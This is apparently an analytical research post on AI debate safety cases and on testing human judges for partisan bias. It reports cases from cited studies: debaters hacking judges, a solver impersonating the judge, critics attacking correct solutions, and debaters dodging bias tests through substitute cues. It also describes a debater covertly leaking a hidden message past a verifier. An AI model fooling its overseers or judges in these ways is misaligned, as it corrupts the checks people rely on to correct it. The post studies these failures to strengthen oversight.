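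Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can make this argument convincingly with current techniques. Even the first claim is in doubt. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the version of debate intended in the sketch, in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or fell into uninformative routines instead of settling into honest play. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and the training method. They started from a model with only one billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), written from the perspective of safety assurance, finds significant limitations in how alignment researchers build safety cases generally.

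### Where the judges come in

The second claim depends on human judgment. Nobody can check the system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure that follows every branch of the argument and puts every endpoint to a simulated human judge. That procedure is far too large to run, but debate is meant to reach the same answers by following only one branch. Those answers are useful only if the judges are good, so the developer has to show that human judges' systematic error is limited and that simulating them adds little more.

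For questions with checkable answers, Buhl and colleagues suggest comparing people's judgments with the truth. For other questions, they suggest checking whether the judgments look reasonable and show any known biases. An identity-sensitivity test on human judges is a check of this kind. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that people may have biases nobody has thought to check for, and that it is hard to say how much systematic error is acceptable.

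Party loyalty is also only one of many biases. The *Cognitive Science* agenda from AISI lists limited attention and flawed reasoning, and Recchia and colleagues studied confirmation bias about the AI system itself. A panel could pass every party-label test and still have all these problems.

The test is better at refuting the claim about judges than at supporting it. Suppose the safety case requires judges to be wrong at most 1% of the time on questions with one right answer. The average error rate is at least half the gap between two equal camps, so a gap of more than two points would violate that requirement. A gap of zero would be compatible with any error rate. The researcher would need about 10,700 judges per camp even to rule out a two-point gap, compared with 1,700 for a five-point gap.

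More fundamentally, the sketch covers conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and deliberately leaves out value judgments, so a result about the highway bill adds nothing to it as written. Buhl and colleagues expect moral and emotional bias to matter less in AI research. A developer who wanted to use debate on value questions would have to rewrite the second claim, because a limit on mistakes only makes sense if some answers are correct. AISI similarly assumes in its agenda that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory.

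AI research also involves contested judgments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to whether a new AI agent is scheming. Existing oversight methods assume one person can give a clear and correct answer to each such question, but experts may disagree. An identity-sensitivity test might be useful here with a different cue, such as the name of the laboratory that ran the experiment.

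### Errors in unknown places

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the sketch, proposed a way to live with some systematic error in the UK AISI post on dodging it. The proposal assumes that human judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, though nobody knows which questions those are. (This ε limits the judges' errors, whereas in the safety case it limits the system's.)

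In the modified debate, Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false, but Bob may also overrule the judge on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of μ. If there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, Bob can overrule the judge on 100 of them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when some argument survives every possible choice of those 100. Such an argument would also survive the judges' real mistakes, wherever they are. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters have realistic limits.

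Irving had hoped experiments could verify this ε. Wei Dai objected to it in the comment about measuring judges' error rates without the true answers. Dai also offered a pessimistic analogy, while doubting its relevance. If the questions that bear on one problem are a tiny fraction of all questions, Bob can overrule all of them. For instance, if questions about blockades make up 0.2% of μ and ε is 1%, Alice can't win the highway debate by appealing to the judge's views on blockades, however good the case for the bill.

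Irving replied that the developer has roughly two options. The first is to compare the ordinary judges' answers with more accurate ones, which the developer can sometimes get by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. This also requires knowing μ, which Irving concedes is hard. The second is to choose an ε that keeps the system useful, by raising it until the work gets worse and then lowering it a little. Irving says this option "isn't amazing".

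The first option measures how often the judges disagree with the expensive team, which equals their error rate only if the team is always right. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 400 yes-or-no questions, or 3%. If the team is right on every question, the judges' error rate is 3%. If the team is wrong on 10% of them, the judges' error rate is between 7% and 13%. On the highway bill, the expensive team's answer would be a kind of reflective standard. If the team and the judges share a partisan assumption, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

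Setting ε by usefulness avoids the measurement problem because it doesn't require measuring how often judges are wrong. A developer might find that the system stops being useful when ε is above 5% and settle on 4%, while the judges are in fact wrong 10% of the time. The protocol would then tolerate less error than it contained. This is still a reasonable way to get as much protection as possible while keeping the system useful, provided that nobody presents the 4% as an estimate of the judges' error rate.

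### Questions that trained debaters bring about

The assumption also depends on which questions μ contains. Irving distinguishes the questions people ordinarily receive from those that trained debaters bring about, which may be very different. Debaters could steer towards strange questions that are rare in ordinary life and that judges reliably get wrong.

A simple bound shows how bad this could get. If trained debaters make no question more than k times as common as it ordinarily is, then

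error rate on the debaters' questions ≤ k × ε.

If ε is 2% and k is 15, the judges could be wrong 30% of the time without having become any worse at judging. This would happen if the debaters drew 30% of their questions from the 2% that judges get wrong. The assumption about ordinary questions does not limit k.

Identity effects can grow in the same way. Suppose the average gap between Republican and Democratic judges, measured debate by debate, is two points on ordinary transcripts. If a few kinds of transcript produce most of that gap, debaters who learn to write them could raise it to as much as 30 points with the same k. The panel would then pass a test with a five-point margin on ordinary debates but fail it on the trained debaters' transcripts.

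A toy experiment shows how a judge can be reliable on ordinary evidence but easy to exploit when an agent chooses the evidence. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the judge is a small image classifier that sees only 4 of a picture's 36 squares. The experimenters trained it on randomly chosen squares and then froze it. A stronger agent picked a label for the picture and the squares to support it. As the agent got better at persuading the judge, it picked the right label less often, with declines of 3.1% to 22.8% across six sets of images. When an opponent chose half the squares, accuracy stayed roughly level, though it was never much better than with randomly chosen squares. This result is encouraging for debate, but the experiment used only small pictures and a judge without loyalties that an agent could exploit.

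Irving points out that the developer can always tell from trained debaters' behaviour which questions they produce. The researcher can therefore run the identity-sensitivity test on transcripts from the finished system instead of early ones. If training continues during use, as the sketch requires, the researcher needs to repeat the test. Testing one cue in one transcript costs about $62,000, so ten rounds would cost about $620,000.

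### When training or selection targets the judge

A judge's verdicts can get worse during training even if the judge never changes. *research update rl on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes training runs on competition mathematics with a fixed AI judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In one version of the debate, it agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final speech, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. Yet the solutions kept improving, so a developer who looked only at them might not have noticed that the verdicts were getting worse.

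Kenton and colleagues' results are more favourable to debate. Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. With a critic limited to a set number of words, this didn't happen, and the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer. Kenton and colleagues still think that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them. They also warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

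Selection can have this effect without training. In Arcadia Alignment's *debate with self play best of n optimization*, researchers generated many answers to each question and favoured those the judge scored highest. On ten coding questions, stronger selection raised the win rate and lowered accuracy, but adding a critic removed the problem.

A developer can also choose the judges' instructions by their results on the identity-sensitivity test itself. Suppose the developer tries 40 versions, and in every version the true gap is exactly at the margin. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. The developer could then report a pass for a panel no better than the other 39. Testing the winning version again, with new judges and new debates, would expose most of these flukes.

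Training the debaters to pass the tests is harder to correct for. If the developer penalizes them whenever a party label moves the verdict, they may learn to drop the label and mention pickup trucks or college campuses instead. Results on the label test would then improve even though the debaters still appealed to the same loyalties. The developer could keep some cues out of training and use them only for the final test, but this would stop helping once the developer also used results on those cues to choose between systems.

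### Right verdicts that steer beliefs

Even a reliably correct verdict doesn't show what else the judge came to believe during the debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The debater who correctly says it is unsafe wins, but picks evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody asked about. In the highway debate, a debater could prove that blockades delay ambulances using only examples from climate activists. The verdict on the delays would be right under either party label, but the judges might think worse of environmentalists afterward.

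Holland and colleagues work this out in a mathematical model. Alice reports a long series of probabilities, and Bob can challenge any that are too far off. Alice shifts each report by a small amount Δ, up or down depending on the hidden message. If Δ is small enough, no single report is far enough off for a challenge to succeed, and Alice's chance of winning barely changes. But over T rounds, the information leaked to the verifier grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a ceiling. If Alice halves Δ, she needs four times as many rounds to leak the same amount.

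Under one proposal, Bob can also challenge the average error over the last W rounds. The smallest consistent shift he can detect is then proportional to 1/√W, so quadrupling the window halves the shift that Alice can get away with. For shifts above that size, Alice's chance of winning falls to at most 1 in 150, compared with at least 3 in 5 if she reports honestly. The added challenge also means more work for the verifier.

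The model has no human judges, and real debaters rarely argue by reporting a series of probabilities. Still, it does identify something an identity-sensitivity test would miss, because the test compares only verdicts. A researcher could ask judges about related beliefs before and after the debate, but would have to guess which beliefs to ask about.

### What each result licenses

A pass on the highway debates supports only the first claim in this table:

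| Claim | Does a pass support it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| This cue moved these judges' verdicts on these debates by less than the stated margin. | Yes | The researcher measured this directly, with the usual small chance of a false pass. |
| The verdict is correct. | No | Judges can ignore the senator's party and be wrong under both labels. |
| No other cue matters. | No | The researcher changed only the party label. |
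| Stronger debaters would not find a cue that works. | No | Further training changes what the judges read. |
| The judges would endorse the verdict on reflection. | No | The test records what they decided after reading one transcript. |

A developer can act on a failed test. Suppose 56% of the panel supports a bill when its sponsor is a Republican and 46% when the sponsor is a Democrat. The developer has good reason to investigate whether the judges were loyal to a party or were using the label as evidence about the bill. Until that is clear, the developer can avoid training on the verdict, so that the debaters don't learn to exploit the label. The developer can also report both percentages to whoever decides on the bill. Reversing the verdict would be a mistake, because the test gives no reason to prefer the answer under either label.

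Withholding verdicts removes the most divisive debates from training, so the system learns mostly from questions on which identity matters least. It also lets a losing debater avoid the loss. If a withheld debate gave each side a reward of 0.5, a debater heading for 0.25 would gain by planting a cue that made the verdict unusable.

### Whether a limited test is worth running

The reason to run the test is that a safety argument has to deal with particular errors one at a time, and this one is fairly easy to look for. Buhl and colleagues hope that several independent arguments could make a decent safety case even if each has flaws. But people may read a pass as evidence that the judges are sound, and then relax other checks.

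How much a pass should change anyone's mind depends on how often bad panels pass. Suppose a developer is 60% confident that the judges' systematic error is within the limit. Suppose also that panels within the limit pass 90% of the time, and panels outside it pass 75% of the time because most of them err for reasons unrelated to party. By Bayes' rule, a pass should raise the developer's confidence to only 64%, and a failure should lower it to 38%.

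Passing five such tests, each with a different identity cue, would raise confidence to 79% if the results were independent. But if the tests miss the same bad panels and always give the same result, passing all five is no more evidence than passing one, and confidence should stay at 64%. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that treating related pieces of evidence as independent produces overconfidence in safety assessments.

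With numbers like these, the test is useful mainly because it might fail. It is worth running if the developer would respond to a failure by investigating it and stopping training on the affected verdicts. A developer who would ignore a failure can gain only a pass to quote, and could do real harm by using it to justify a smaller audit or a weaker restriction on the debaters. The safety case should therefore cite a pass only for the narrow claim about the cue, and list untested cues and further training as things that could undermine the case.
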